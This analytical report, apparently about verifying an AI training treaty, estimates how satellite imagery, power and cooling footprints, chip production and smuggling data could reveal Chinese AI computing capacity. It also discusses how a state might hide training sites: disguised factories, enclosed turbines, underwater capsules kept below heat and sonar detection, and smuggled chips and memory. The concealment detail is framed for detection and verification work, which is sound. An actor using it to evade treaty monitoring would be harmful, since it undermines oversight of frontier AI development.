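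People who work at a data center can report who uses it and for what, which satellites cannot photograph. Lawfare describes shared data centers where short-term local contractors constantly swap servers, and warns that a contractor could plant surveillance equipment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a secret network of tens of thousands of small sites would need so many technicians that nobody could guarantee their silence. A single large site needs fewer technicians, but it needs more if it runs on Huawei's chips, because there are more chips to repair.

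AI may make such sources more valuable but harder to recruit. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, expects AI to flood intelligence agencies with disinformation and make electronic communication less secure. It also notes that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where foreign officers will meet their sources, so recruiting a technician inside a secret Chinese data center could become harder.

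### Why construction is easier to see

Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening. Builders clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame and a roof, and then install the cooling equipment and substations. Many of these changes are large enough to follow in free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2, whose pixels are ten meters wide. Once the building is running, little outside it changes except the cars in the parking lot.

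FAS followed one such project at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, where Khazna was building a 100 MW data center. Images from May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, show cleared ground and construction yards. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but images from that month show unfinished foundations. The steel frame was still nearing completion in August. Khazna had first promised to open the site by September 2025 and later moved the completion of its first phase to December 2026, which matches the images much better.

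FAS suggests that, before the roof covers them, the foundations can also show where the rows of racks will stand. An analyst could use this to estimate how many there will be.

Construction can warn a government of a rival's training run. The reference run lasts only four months, so an observer who first notices the site when training starts has little time to react, while one who notices the cleared land may have a year or more. Less efficient chips probably lengthen construction somewhat, because builders have to install more than twice as many chillers and transformers, although a rival in a hurry can hire more crews.

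Construction gives no warning if nobody was watching at the time, or if the developer moves into an existing building. A treaty that takes effect after the construction boom of the 2020s would have both problems. Its inspectors would have to search old images for sites finished years earlier.

### The 10 MW threshold

How small a data center outsiders can find depends on the traces it leaves. Koopmanschap and Barten compare these traces for facilities of four sizes. They assume about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent. The third column below shows the power each facility would need if the same computing took 2.3 times as much.

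| Computing capacity | Power | Power at 2.3 times | Cooling equipment outside | Where similar equipment is common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 100 MW | 230 MW | Many cooling towers or large chiller plants | Heavy industry |
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | 23 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | 2.3 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
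| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | 0.23 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

Data centers become much harder to detect somewhere below 10 MW because they can be cooled by a few rooftop chillers, which are not suspicious, instead of large cooling towers. Such towers are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW data center fits into about 2,000 square meters, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of towers next to a small building is suspicious.

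Cooling equipment would be a little less conspicuous at a data center that used Huawei's hardware. At 10 MW, that hardware would fill about four times as many racks as Nvidia's, so the cooling equipment would stand next to a larger building.

There are also more candidates at smaller sizes. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The first range is probably too low because it leaves out many Chinese sites.

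The direct evidence for the threshold is thin. It comes from a program that the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, and the program might well have found a site of 6 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many sites above 10 MW it recognized. If there were only 30, the program could have recognized them all and still miss almost 10 percent of such sites in general.

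They also give no rate of false alarms, which matters a lot when searching a whole country. If China had a million buildings large enough to check and Clymer's program wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, analysts would have to examine 10,000 false alarms to find perhaps a few hundred real data centers. The program shows that a computer can recognize a data center in a picture, which is easier than finding one among a million other buildings. The risk of false alarms may explain why FAS is more pessimistic. It doubts that analysts can find even hyperscale sites (which it defines as at least 50 to 100 MW) without some idea of where to look, and it considers automated detection mostly conceptual so far.

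Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their number rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways of monitoring AI computing without the other side's help, which suggests that it does not consider their present abilities sufficient. 10 MW seems a reasonable rough guide to what outsiders can find when nobody is hiding anything and they have some idea of where to look.

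### Hidden sites on land

Koopmanschap and Barten expect hiding a site of 100,000 H100e to be difficult but can't rule it out. The easiest disguise is probably an ordinary industrial building. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser note in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) that ordinary trucks can deliver the equipment and that workers coming and going at a factory don't arouse suspicion.

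Less efficient chips make this kind of concealment considerably harder, because the disguise also has to account for the site's electricity use and cooling equipment. Many factories use 10 MW, but far fewer use 100 MW. If less efficient chips needed 230 MW to do the same work, the operator would have to imitate something like an aluminum smelter, and an analyst could check whether any aluminum leaves the site.

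An operator that generates its own electricity doesn't appear in the utility's records, but it still needs space for generators and a supply of fuel. Musk's xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus data center in Memphis. A flight over the site in 2025 revealed 35, and after public complaints the company began to remove the extra ones. That is 2.3 times the permitted number, which happens to be close to the efficiency gap. A site that needed 15 turbines with the more efficient hardware would therefore need about 35 with the less efficient hardware, an increase like the one people noticed in Memphis. A hidden site could enclose its turbines in a building, though their exhaust would still be hot.

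Underground sites hide the building, and technicians can still work in them. But Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying a data center would lengthen construction from the usual 18 to 30 months to between four and a half and twelve and a half years, by which time the chips originally planned would be badly out of date. Using an existing mine would save some of the digging. Teague and colleagues point out that builders can also disguise the work as mining or civil engineering.

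All the heat from an underground site has to reach the surface, and 2.3 times as much heat needs larger shafts, pipes or outlets. Seismic sensors can pick up vibrations from compressors and fans, but they have to be close to the site, and damping can weaken the signal. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore consider them useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching.

A site's purpose can stay hidden even when its location is public. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* speculates about a complex of about 1,500 acres in southwest Beijing, where the Financial Times reported signs of underground construction. There is no public evidence of AI computing there. But guards and secrecy are normal at a military headquarters, so an observer could watch the complex for years without learning whether it contains a data center. The most useful clue might be a supply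 of power and cooling too large for a headquarters. Less efficient chips would make that clue stronger because they need more of both for the same amount of computing.

### Underwater data centers

An underwater data center is a sealed capsule on the seabed, with a cable to the shore for power and data. Seawater removes the heat, so there are no chillers or cooling towers to see in satellite images. Microsoft ran a 240-kilowatt capsule with 864 servers off Orkney in Scotland from 2018 to 2020. Less than 1 percent of the servers failed, about an eighth of the usual rate on land, but Microsoft ended the project in 2024. China's Highlander is the only company that operates such data centers commercially. Its newest one, off Shanghai, is only partly underwater and ran at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026.

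Teague and colleagues ask whether a state could hide 100,000 H100e in capsules on the seabed. They estimate that this would take 150 to 200 MW, or 75 to 100 capsules of 2 MW each, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. The chips alone would use 70 MW. The rest would cover other server parts, the network, and some allowance for newer and denser hardware. Submarine cables could supply the power, since existing ones carry a gigawatt or more. Cooling would be easier than on land.

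Maintenance is the main obstacle to running a data center underwater. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, 419 unexpected interruptions occurred in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions increase in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 H100s would have one every half hour. A technician on land can often fix the problem by cleaning a fiber or plugging a part back in, but a crew would have to raise an underwater capsule first. A rich state could install many spare chips and connections and route the work around failures, but Teague and colleagues expect this to take a lot of money and time.

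Huawei's hardware would make this worse. Measured by 16-bit speed, 100,000 H100e takes about 40,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 127,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. In CloudMatrix systems, that many Ascend chips would use about 2.3 million optical transceivers. Teague and colleagues call optical failures arguably the most severe reliability problem, and the nitrogen that protects servers from corrosion in a sealed capsule does nothing to prevent them.

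Once the capsules are running, their heat is hard to detect. The water warms according to a simple formula:

temperature rise = waste heat ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of the cluster × depth of mixing)

A current of 0.17 meters per second would limit the warming of the water to 0.3°C, which is within the sea's natural variation, if a cluster released 200 MW of heat, was 100 meters wide and its heat mixed to a depth of 10 meters. Most coastal currents are considerably faster. If the same computing produced 2.3 times as much heat, the current would need to be 0.38 meters per second, or somewhat less if the operator spread the capsules over a wider area. That narrows the choice of location, but many coasts would probably still be suitable. Calm water is much riskier. In a lake, 150 MW would warm the surface by about 0.7 to 2.4°C, and 2.3 times as much heat would warm it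 by 1.6 to 5.5°C.

Sound is a slightly better clue. The transformers in the capsules hum at 100 or 120 hertz, depending on the local grid, and Teague and colleagues estimate that a floating microphone could detect this from 5 to 20 kilometers away. A country's territorial waters extend 22 kilometers from its coast, so the observer would probably have to place the microphone inside them secretly. With 2.3 times as many capsules, the hum would be 3.6 decibels louder. The study's simple model then gives a range 1.7 times as long, 9 to 35 kilometers, though it overstates long distances in shallow water. In a favorable place, the observer could then listen from international waters. But ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequency, so the observer would still have to send a sonar vehicle to see what is on the seabed.

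An observer has the best chance of finding such a cluster during construction. About 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables it needs. These ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can find those that turn their transmitters off. The capsules have to come from shipyards that can build large pressure vessels. Teague and colleagues assume there are 20 to 30 such yards, and satellites can watch them too. If the cluster needed 2.3 times the power, the yards would have to build about 170 to 230 capsules instead of 75 to 100, which would be harder to disguise as normal business.

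A state that laid its cables before anyone was watching would avoid most of this, but ships would still have to return for maintenance. Teague and colleagues conclude that underwater sites are possible, but that using them to evade a treaty would be much harder than using underground or disguised ones.

### When 2.3 times the power matters

The efficiency gap makes little difference to how easily a large site in the open can be found. At either 195 MW or 450 MW, the site for the reference run is far above the size at which satellite searches start to miss data centers.

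Near 10 MW, the efficiency gap can determine whether outsiders notice a data center. In 120 days at 40 percent utilization, a 10 MW data center can complete about 5 × 10^25 FLOP on Nvidia's chips but only 2.2 × 10^25 on Huawei's. A training run between these sizes could stay below 10 MW with Nvidia's chips but would need more than that with Huawei's to finish in the same time. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is probably just inside this range. A developer using Huawei's chips can also stay below 10 MW by training for longer.

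Most proposed treaty limits are outside this range. Of the four proposals Koopmanschap and Barten list, one would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, one above 10^25 and two above 10^27. A run of 10^25 FLOP in 120 days would need about 2 MW on Nvidia's machines and 4.5 MW on Huawei's, so satellites could easily miss either. They would probably find a 10^27 run on either company's machines, unless the violator hid the site.

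No single size threshold applies when a violator tries to hide a data center. A hidden 200 MW site may escape detection while a careless 20 MW site is found. At any size, though, using more power makes concealment harder, because the operator has to explain or conceal more turbines, waste heat and deliveries, and keep more technicians quiet. Nobody has measured how much this raises the chance of discovery, but it is probably the main way the efficiency gap helps the observer.

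## Estimating the computing power of a data center already found

After finding a data center, an outsider still has to estimate its computing power. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is the best-documented Chinese example. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) starts from satellite images and estimates the campus's computing power in H100-equivalents. Each step of the estimate adds some error, and the largest can come from misjudging the type of chip, which satellite images don't show.

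### From fans to megawatts

The campus has three zones, West, South and North, with nearly identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye left the North zone out of their estimate because they saw so little cooling equipment there. One building had three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and another had nothing they could make out. AI servers tend to draw more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, so buildings with so little cooling probably hold no powerful AI chips. The equipment had not changed for at least six months, so Huawei did not seem to be installing more.

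That left four buildings with crowded roofs, two in the West zone and two in the South. For these, Cottier and Bye used Epoch AI's standard formula:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Epoch estimates the capacity of each cooling unit with a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model uses the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it covers. The cooling overhead is slightly above 1 because power supplies and lights also give off heat.

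Epoch AI demonstrates the first part of the calculation on a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, for which the model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site lists 144,480 gallons of water per minute, which converts to about 212 MW. The same method gives 286 MW of IT power for the four buildings at Horinger.

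The model is not always this accurate. Based on product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be twice or half the estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch had reference figures, its estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of them, but it had used the same data to adjust the model, which makes this a weaker test. Epoch expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

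Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause much larger errors. Epoch first thought the fans at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin were part of evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The fans were part of air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat per fan.

### Which buildings are running

Cooling equipment shows how much power a building could use, so the next question is whether the building is operating. In one image of Horinger, water vapor hangs over at least one cooling tower. In others, the fans have colored fringes because satellites record different colors at slightly different moments, and a turning fan appears in a different position in each color. Cars parked outside one of the buildings are another sign of activity.

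Epoch AI uses such signs to estimate that the first building started running in June 2025, the second in May 2026 and the third in August 2026. The fourth looked finished in August, but nothing suggested that it was running. A local government announcement then mentioned a completion filing from around September 23, and Epoch allows three more months for installing the servers.

Snow in a chiller's fan openings also suggests that the chiller is off, because warm air from a running chiller would melt it. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes snow there in some chillers at a data center in Hebei province in December 2025.

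Epoch also assumes that the buildings at Horinger are not full. About 76 percent of the racks in the surrounding district, the Horinger New Area, are reportedly occupied. Applying this rate lowers the estimate for the four buildings from 286 to 216 MW, of which the three running buildings account for 170 MW. Since the rate is an average for the whole district, Huawei's AI buildings could be fuller or emptier. If the three running buildings were full, they would use about 224 MW.

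### From megawatts to chips

Cottier and Bye had no direct evidence of which chips Huawei installed in each building. They assumed that Huawei uses its own chips and that these take four months to go from sale to operation, then looked up which ones Huawei was selling at the right time. From this they estimated that the first building has mostly Ascend 910C chips and some older 910Bs, and that the others have only 910Cs. The three running buildings would hold about 105,000 of the 910C and 8,000 of the 910B. This works out to 1.5 kW per chip, close to what Huawei's CloudMatrix machine draws per chip.

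Each 910C counts as 0.76 H100e and each 910B as about a third of one. The total is 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. As a check, Cottier and Bye compared the number of chips at the site with Huawei's sales. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of the 910C by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have received 11 percent of them, which is plausible for a flagship site.

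Measuring Horinger in H100e probably overstates its capacity for training. Epoch rates the 910C by its speed on 8-bit whole numbers, but for most frontier training the chip would have to use 16-bit arithmetic, which runs at half that speed. At 50 percent utilization, the reference run would take Horinger about nine months instead of 144 days.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Colossus 2 has far more computing capacity than Horinger. The table gives Epoch's estimates for both sites as of November 6, 2026. The estimate for Colossus 2 has applied since June and the estimate for Horinger since August.

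| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Colossus 2 ÷ Horinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW | 5.6 |
| Computing capacity | 81,000 H100e | 1,112,000 H100e | 14 |
| Power per H100e | 2.1 kW | 0.85 kW | 0.4 |

In late November, Epoch AI raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 18 times Horinger's capacity, at the same power per H100e.

Horinger's estimated power per H100e is about two and a half times that of Colossus 2, close to the 2.3-fold efficiency gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's machines. But this does not independently confirm the gap. For Colossus 2, Epoch AI could use SpaceX's stock-market filing, which lists 110,000 GB200 processors, 110,000 GB300s and at least 220,000 more GB300s, with about 830 MW of power for computing in total. For Horinger, the chip count depends on assuming that the chips are Ascends, so the ratio mostly reflects what was already known about Ascends. If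 the buildings held other chips, the true ratio would be different.

Horinger is also smaller than Colossus 2, even though Huawei's chips need more power for the same work. Matching Colossus 2's 1,112,000 H100e with Horinger's hardware would take about 2,300 MW. Huawei has built less than a tenth of that, and Epoch expects the campus to reach only 351 MW by early 2028. The likely reason is that Huawei can't make enough chips. Most of the world's largest data centers are in the United States, despite its more efficient chips.

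Other Chinese sites are somewhat larger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 221 MW and 123,000 H100e for a campus elsewhere in Inner Mongolia, and projects 700 MW for 2027. It assumes the same 910C chips but arrives at 1.8 kW per H100e instead of 2.1, probably because it assumes a different power draw for the rest of the equipment. Epoch's conversion from megawatts to computing power can therefore vary by 15 percent or more even when the assumed chip is the same.

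### The same 170 MW with other chips

Epoch estimates that Alibaba's data center at Zhangbei, the one with snow on its chillers, uses 169 MW, almost the same as Horinger. But Epoch estimates its computing power at only 32,000 H100e, because it thinks the chips are Nvidia's H20. Nvidia made this chip for the Chinese market and limited its arithmetic speed to comply with American export controls.

The next table shows how much computing 170 MW could support with different chips, using the power per H100e that Epoch's estimates imply for real sites. The last column assumes 40 percent utilization.

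| Chips in the buildings | Power per H100e | Computing capacity | Time for the reference run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 and B300, as at Colossus 2 | 0.85 kW | 200,000 H100e | 73 days |
| Ascend 910C and some 910B, as at Horinger | 2.1 kW | 81,000 H100e | 180 days, or 360 in 16-bit arithmetic |
| Ascend 950DT, as planned at Horinger | 3.6 kW | 47,000 H100e | 310 days |
| Nvidia H20, as at Zhangbei | 5.3 kW | 32,000 H100e | 460 days |

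The computing capacity varies by a factor of six depending on the chips, while the power estimate is usually right to within a factor of 1.4. An analyst who doesn't know which chips are installed would therefore gain little from counting the fans more carefully.

The figure for the 950DT is the least certain, because it comes from a projection for a sixth building that Huawei has not finished. The projection implies an efficiency gap of more than four, but Cunningham's figures suggest a gap of 1.7 to three, so Epoch's power estimate for the new building may be too high. The 950DT looks worse than the older 910C only because of how H100e counts 8-bit arithmetic. It can train with 8-bit floating-point numbers, so it would finish the reference run sooner than a 910C that has to use 16 bits.

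The efficiency gap makes it harder to estimate a data center's computing power from its electricity use when an observer doesn't know which chips are inside. If all the chips a rival might own did the same work per watt, the observer could convert megawatts into computing power without knowing this. The gap also matters little if the rival has only one kind of chip, because the observer can use that chip's known efficiency. But Chinese companies own both Huawei and Nvidia chips, and the wider the efficiency gap between them, the less accurately an observer can estimate computing power from electricity use.

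An analyst cannot reliably infer which chips a data center uses from its region or owner. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) quotes a senior American official who believed that DeepSeek had used Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips and that they were probably at its data center in Inner Mongolia. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of the chips and did not say how the government knew about them. Horinger is also in Inner Mongolia, as is the site where DeepSeek plans to install Huawei's 950DT chips. According to TechNode, the Huawei chips would take up only part of that site's eventual capacity.

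Even Huawei does not seem to use only its own chips, since Epoch believes Huawei's Wuhu campus contains many Nvidia H20s. The confidence interval for Horinger ends at 141,000 H100e, well below the 200,000 that the same power would support with Nvidia's B200 and B300. Cottier and Bye evidently consider it very unlikely that Horinger has those chips. That seems reasonable for Huawei's flagship, but the H20s at Wuhu are a reason for some caution.

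Floor area may help identify the machines inside, because Huawei's CloudMatrix machines fill about four times as many racks as Nvidia's for the same power. A building that is large relative to its cooling therefore fits Huawei's machines better than Nvidia's. But an operator could defeat this test by spreading Nvidia racks over a larger building.

How much the uncertainty matters depends on the observer's purpose. An analyst estimating China's total computing power can assume the most likely chip at each site and hope that some of the errors cancel out. A treaty inspector looking for a forbidden run would have to allow for the best chips the other side could own, and so would treat every 170 MW site as capable of the reference run in 73 days. This would produce many false alarms.

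### Training, serving and ordinary cloud work

Even if analysts knew which chips a data center had, they would still not know what the chips were used for. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to serve many customers and applications. Huawei's documentation indicates that the campus has "hypernode" servers, which Huawei designed mainly for large AI models, but these servers can both train models and answer users' questions. VNET says its Ulanqab campus is oriented toward language models and handles requests related to training.

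At most sites, training is probably the smaller part of the work. ChinaTalk estimated how much computing Chinese companies need by working backward from the models they train and serve. Its minimum for the whole country was 558,000 H100e, including about 128,000 for a dedicated training cluster used only part of the time. If this is roughly right, training and research account for less than a quarter of the necessary computing. An observer who treated all of Horinger as a training cluster would probably overestimate the largest run it supports.

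A developer can announce a training site long before it can use all of it. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* reports, citing Bloomberg, that Z.ai, a Chinese developer, has finished a data center that uses only Chinese chips and will train its GLM models there. Bloomberg's source did not disclose the location, so outsiders know the site's intended use but not where it is.

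Z.ai has switched on only part of the site. Filling it with 910C chips in CloudMatrix machines would take between 570,000 and 690,000 chips, depending on whether the gigawatt includes cooling. Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips of all kinds in 2025, so this one customer would need most of a year's output. Builders in China can put up data centers much faster than Huawei can fill them, so an estimate based on building size alone could be several times too high. Signs of operation, such as moving fans and water vapor, help correct the estimate.

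### The size of China's fleet

Horinger is a small part of what an observer would have to assess. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 1,000 data centers in China, run by over 60 operators, with a total capacity of more than 24 gigawatts. Another 20 gigawatts have planned completion dates, and companies have announced a further 30. The paper forecasts that the United States will have 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

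Earlier published estimates of China's capacity differed by a factor of 15. Much of the market consists of companies not listed on a stock exchange, including several of the largest landlords and ByteDance, which occupies about a fifth of the country's capacity and rents nearly all of what it uses. Most of the original documents are in Chinese. Everlyn and colleagues built their figure from data on individual buildings, which is a better method than repeating national totals, but outsiders have few independent figures to check it against.

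The fleet of data centers also changes quickly. Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese builders routinely deliver a 100 MW data center in under 12 months, though Huawei took 20 months at Horinger from the start of land clearing to the opening of the first building. At the faster pace, a site large enough for a major training run could open within a year of a nationwide survey and be missing from it.

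Most of the 24 gigawatts isn't used for frontier AI. ChinaTalk estimates from chip supplies that China has access to about 2.8 million H100e, with about 1.8 million of them inside the country. At Horinger's 2.1 kW each, the ones inside China would use just under 4 gigawatts, or about a sixth of the total. The rest is ordinary computing and empty space, since many Chinese data centers have high vacancy rates. So an observer can't simply convert the country's total power capacity into AI computing.

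ChinaTalk's estimate has a wide margin too, with a 90 percent range from 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e. Its separate estimate from demand also came to 2.8 million, which ChinaTalk takes as a sign that both are roughly correct. But this match depends heavily on the assumption that the country uses 20 percent of its AI computing capacity on average. Dividing the estimated demand of 558,000 H100e by 20 percent gives 2.8 million, while 10 percent would give 5.6 million and 30 percent would give 1.9 million. The match is weaker evidence than it appears, because the 20 percent comes from conversations and a range that others had proposed.

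Even a much more accurate estimate of national computing capacity could not rule out one secret training run. On CloudMatrix machines, the reference run would draw 450 MW, less than 2 percent of a national capacity of 24 gigawatts. An observer who knew that capacity to within 10 percent could still miss five such clusters.

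## Homemade, smuggled and rented chips

An observer who can't tell from a building's cooling equipment which chips it holds can instead count chips at their source and try to trace where they went. How well this works depends on where the rival gets its computing power. Chinese developers use chips from Chinese factories, Nvidia chips bought legally or from smugglers, and computing time rented in other countries.

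### Chips from Chinese factories

Huawei sells its Ascend chips mostly inside China, so foreign sellers and customs offices have no record of them. Epoch AI calculates Nvidia's sales from the company's revenue and chip prices, but for Huawei it has to combine other analysts' estimates. Chips from Cambricon, a smaller Chinese company, are easier to count because its annual report states how many units it made and sold.

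Chip factories are harder to hide than chip sales. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that SMIC made all of Huawei's high-volume chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex. But a known factory can switch products without looking different from outside. SMIC used only a small part of its capacity for Huawei's Ascend AI chips because phone processors were better business, and SemiAnalysis warned that this allocation could change quickly.

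Memory supply, especially of scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), is a better guide to how many chips Huawei can finish. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, based on adding up how many chips each source of memory could support.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory without HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM stockpiled in 2024, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
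| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from the Chinese companies CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Together these chips have a computing capacity of 880,000 H100e. Epoch expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips with a capacity of 23 million H100e in the same year, so Huawei's total is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals, the share would be 6 percent.

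A teardown of the 910C found processor dies from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese companies had bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before American export controls took effect in December 2024, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Foreign suppliers therefore had records of many of the parts, but not of the finished chips.

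Epoch expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, an observer has to estimate how much HBM Chinese factories make and how much smugglers bring in. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was starting production of about 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch has to guess Huawei's share of this output, and assumes 75 percent in 2026 and 65 percent in 2028. The rest goes to other Chinese chip designers, whose chips an observer would also have to count.

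Smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a weak point of this method because it is cheap relative to the computing it makes possible. At $15 per gigabyte, a deliberately low price that Epoch uses in one scenario, the HBM for 80,000 Ascend 950DT chips with 96 gigabytes each would cost about $115 million. Smuggling on a much larger scale would be easier to detect. To raise its 2028 output to about 11 percent of Nvidia's, Huawei would have to smuggle in more than $40 billion of HBM that year, which Epoch considers implausible.

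### How much of the supply one run would take

Limited production also limits what a rival can hide. Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, according to the estimate that Cottier and Bye used for Horinger. The reference run would need 309,000 of them at 40 percent utilization or 410,000 at 30 percent, which is 34 to 45 percent of all those sold. The newer 950DT is even scarcer. Epoch expects Huawei to make only 320,000 of them in 2026, and the run would need 240,000 to 320,000.

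A secret project of this size would leave other customers short. The 160,000-chip DeepSeek cluster that TechNode describes would already take half of the 950DTs made in 2026. If a secret buyer took most of the year's output, DeepSeek would have to wait, and many people at DeepSeek and the chipmaker would know about the delay. They might not know the reason, but an intelligence agency could start investigating it.

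The low performance of each Chinese chip helps an observer detect this run more than the chip's energy use does. The same run would take only 96,000 Nvidia B200s, a number much harder to notice in the world's supply.

But the limit is only as reliable as the production estimate. If Huawei had secretly sold 20 percent more 910Cs than analysts believe, the extra 180,000 chips could finish the reference run in about 200 days at 40 percent utilization. Smaller runs wouldn't require any secret production. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 120 days would take 31,000 to 41,000 of the 910Cs, or less than 5 percent of those sold.

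The limit will also loosen as production grows. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make around 1 million H100e a year by 2028. If the chips can train with 8-bit numbers, the reference run would need about 122,000 H100e at 40 percent utilization, an eighth of a year's output. In Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e, and the run would need 1 percent of them or less. A treaty with a fixed limit on training could rely on chip scarcity for a few years at most.

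### How many chips smugglers bring in

Developers in China who can't legally buy Nvidia's more efficient chips can get them on a large black market. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch reasons that every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. It makes a separate estimate of the number of smuggled chips from the evidence on each step.

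For the chips that leave the supply chain, Epoch collected allegations from indictments and news reports. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly 90 percent of this computing capacity. One involves servers from the American company Super Micro, and the other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch then corrects the total:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

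The last term is the most uncertain. Epoch's median is 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gives a median of 530,000 H100e.

For sales inside China, Epoch relies on journalists who contacted the sellers:

smuggled chips = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of chips that go through sellers

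It assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of whom sell between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It also assumes that about 82 percent of the chips pass through such sellers, because some buyers arrange their own smuggling. Converted to H100e, the median estimate from this method is 700,000.

Epoch's final estimate is a weighted average that gives more weight to the first method. The two methods' results are fairly close, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both methods use some of the same cases and their ranges are so wide that they would almost certainly have overlapped anyway.

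Other estimates are not fully independent either. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000. ChinaTalk started from this figure when it estimated 452,000 H100e through 2025, and Epoch took parts of its method for counting sales from CNAS. Smuggling is clearly large, but nobody outside the trade knows its size to within a factor of two.

### What smuggled chips do to the footprint

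If all the smuggled chips were in one place, they would draw about 600 MW of IT power. Epoch's estimate corresponds to about 466,000 chips, of which perhaps 140,000 are B200s or B300s. The total assumes 2 kW for each of these and 1 kW for each older chip. At Colossus 2's rate of 0.85 kW per H100e, it would be 560 MW, with a range of 250 to 1,400 MW across Epoch's confidence interval. Such a site would be easy to find in satellite images, since it would be almost three times the size of VNET's campus at Bayin Ulanqab, one of the largest known in China.

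However, the reference run would need less than a fifth of these chips and would draw 100 to 120 MW, assuming 8-bit numbers and 40 percent utilization. On Huawei's 910C, which has to use 16 bits, it would draw 450 MW. Smuggling can therefore cut the power draw that an observer has to look for by roughly three quarters.

Smuggled chips also distort estimates of computing capacity at known sites. Suppose the 600 MW were spread over many data centers and analysts assumed that all of them used Huawei's chips. At Horinger's 2.1 kW per H100e, the analysts would estimate about 290,000 H100e instead of 660,000.

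Buying enough black-market chips for a large training run would be slow. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. A developer that wanted 122,000 H100s would need about 60 orders of 2,000. Large orders also attract attention. When a broker called William arranged a $120 million purchase for a Chinese appliance maker, its size triggered an inspection by Nvidia.

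A single large scheme could supply the chips much faster. The Super Micro case involves about 141,000 H100e, enough for the reference run if one developer had received them all. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of the $2.5 billion in servers to China, although it says most of the servers went there.

### What smugglers leave behind

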